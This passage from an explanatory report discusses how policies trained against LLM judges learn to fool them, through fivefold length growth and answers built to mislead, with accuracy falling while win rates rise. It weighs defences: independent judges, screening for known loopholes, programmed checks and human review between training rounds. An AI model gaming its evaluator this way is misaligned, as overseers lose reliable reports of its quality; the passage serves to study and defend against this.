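A separate judge helps only if its errors differ from those of the training judge. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the policies misled GPT-4.1 even though they never trained against it. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, which may have made the trick easier to transfer. Developers can also test a judge for known weaknesses before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which published weaknesses a policy goes on to exploit, so that developers can screen judges for those. Screening takes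 few resources compared with a failed training run, but it starts from a list of known tricks, and the policies in the reasoning-judge experiment found theirs unaided.

A program can check answers against known solutions without using a judge. On one such test, the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Rosset and colleagues found that DNO lowered the Orca model's accuracy from 63.5% to 54.2%, even though its AlpacaEval win rate more than tripled. Wu and colleagues found a similar drop with iterative DPO, from 41.9% to 32.3%, while SPPO left accuracy almost unchanged at 42.7%. Jia and colleagues use programmed checks during training to reject answers that break a length or format limit, even if the judge scores them highly, but this works only for requirements that a program can test.

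For everything else, people have to read some of the answers. A few readers would have been enough in both the replication and the reasoning-judge experiment, because fivefold growth in length and answers designed to mislead are easy to notice. In DNO, the natural time to read the answers is between rounds, before the new pairs enter the next round's training data.
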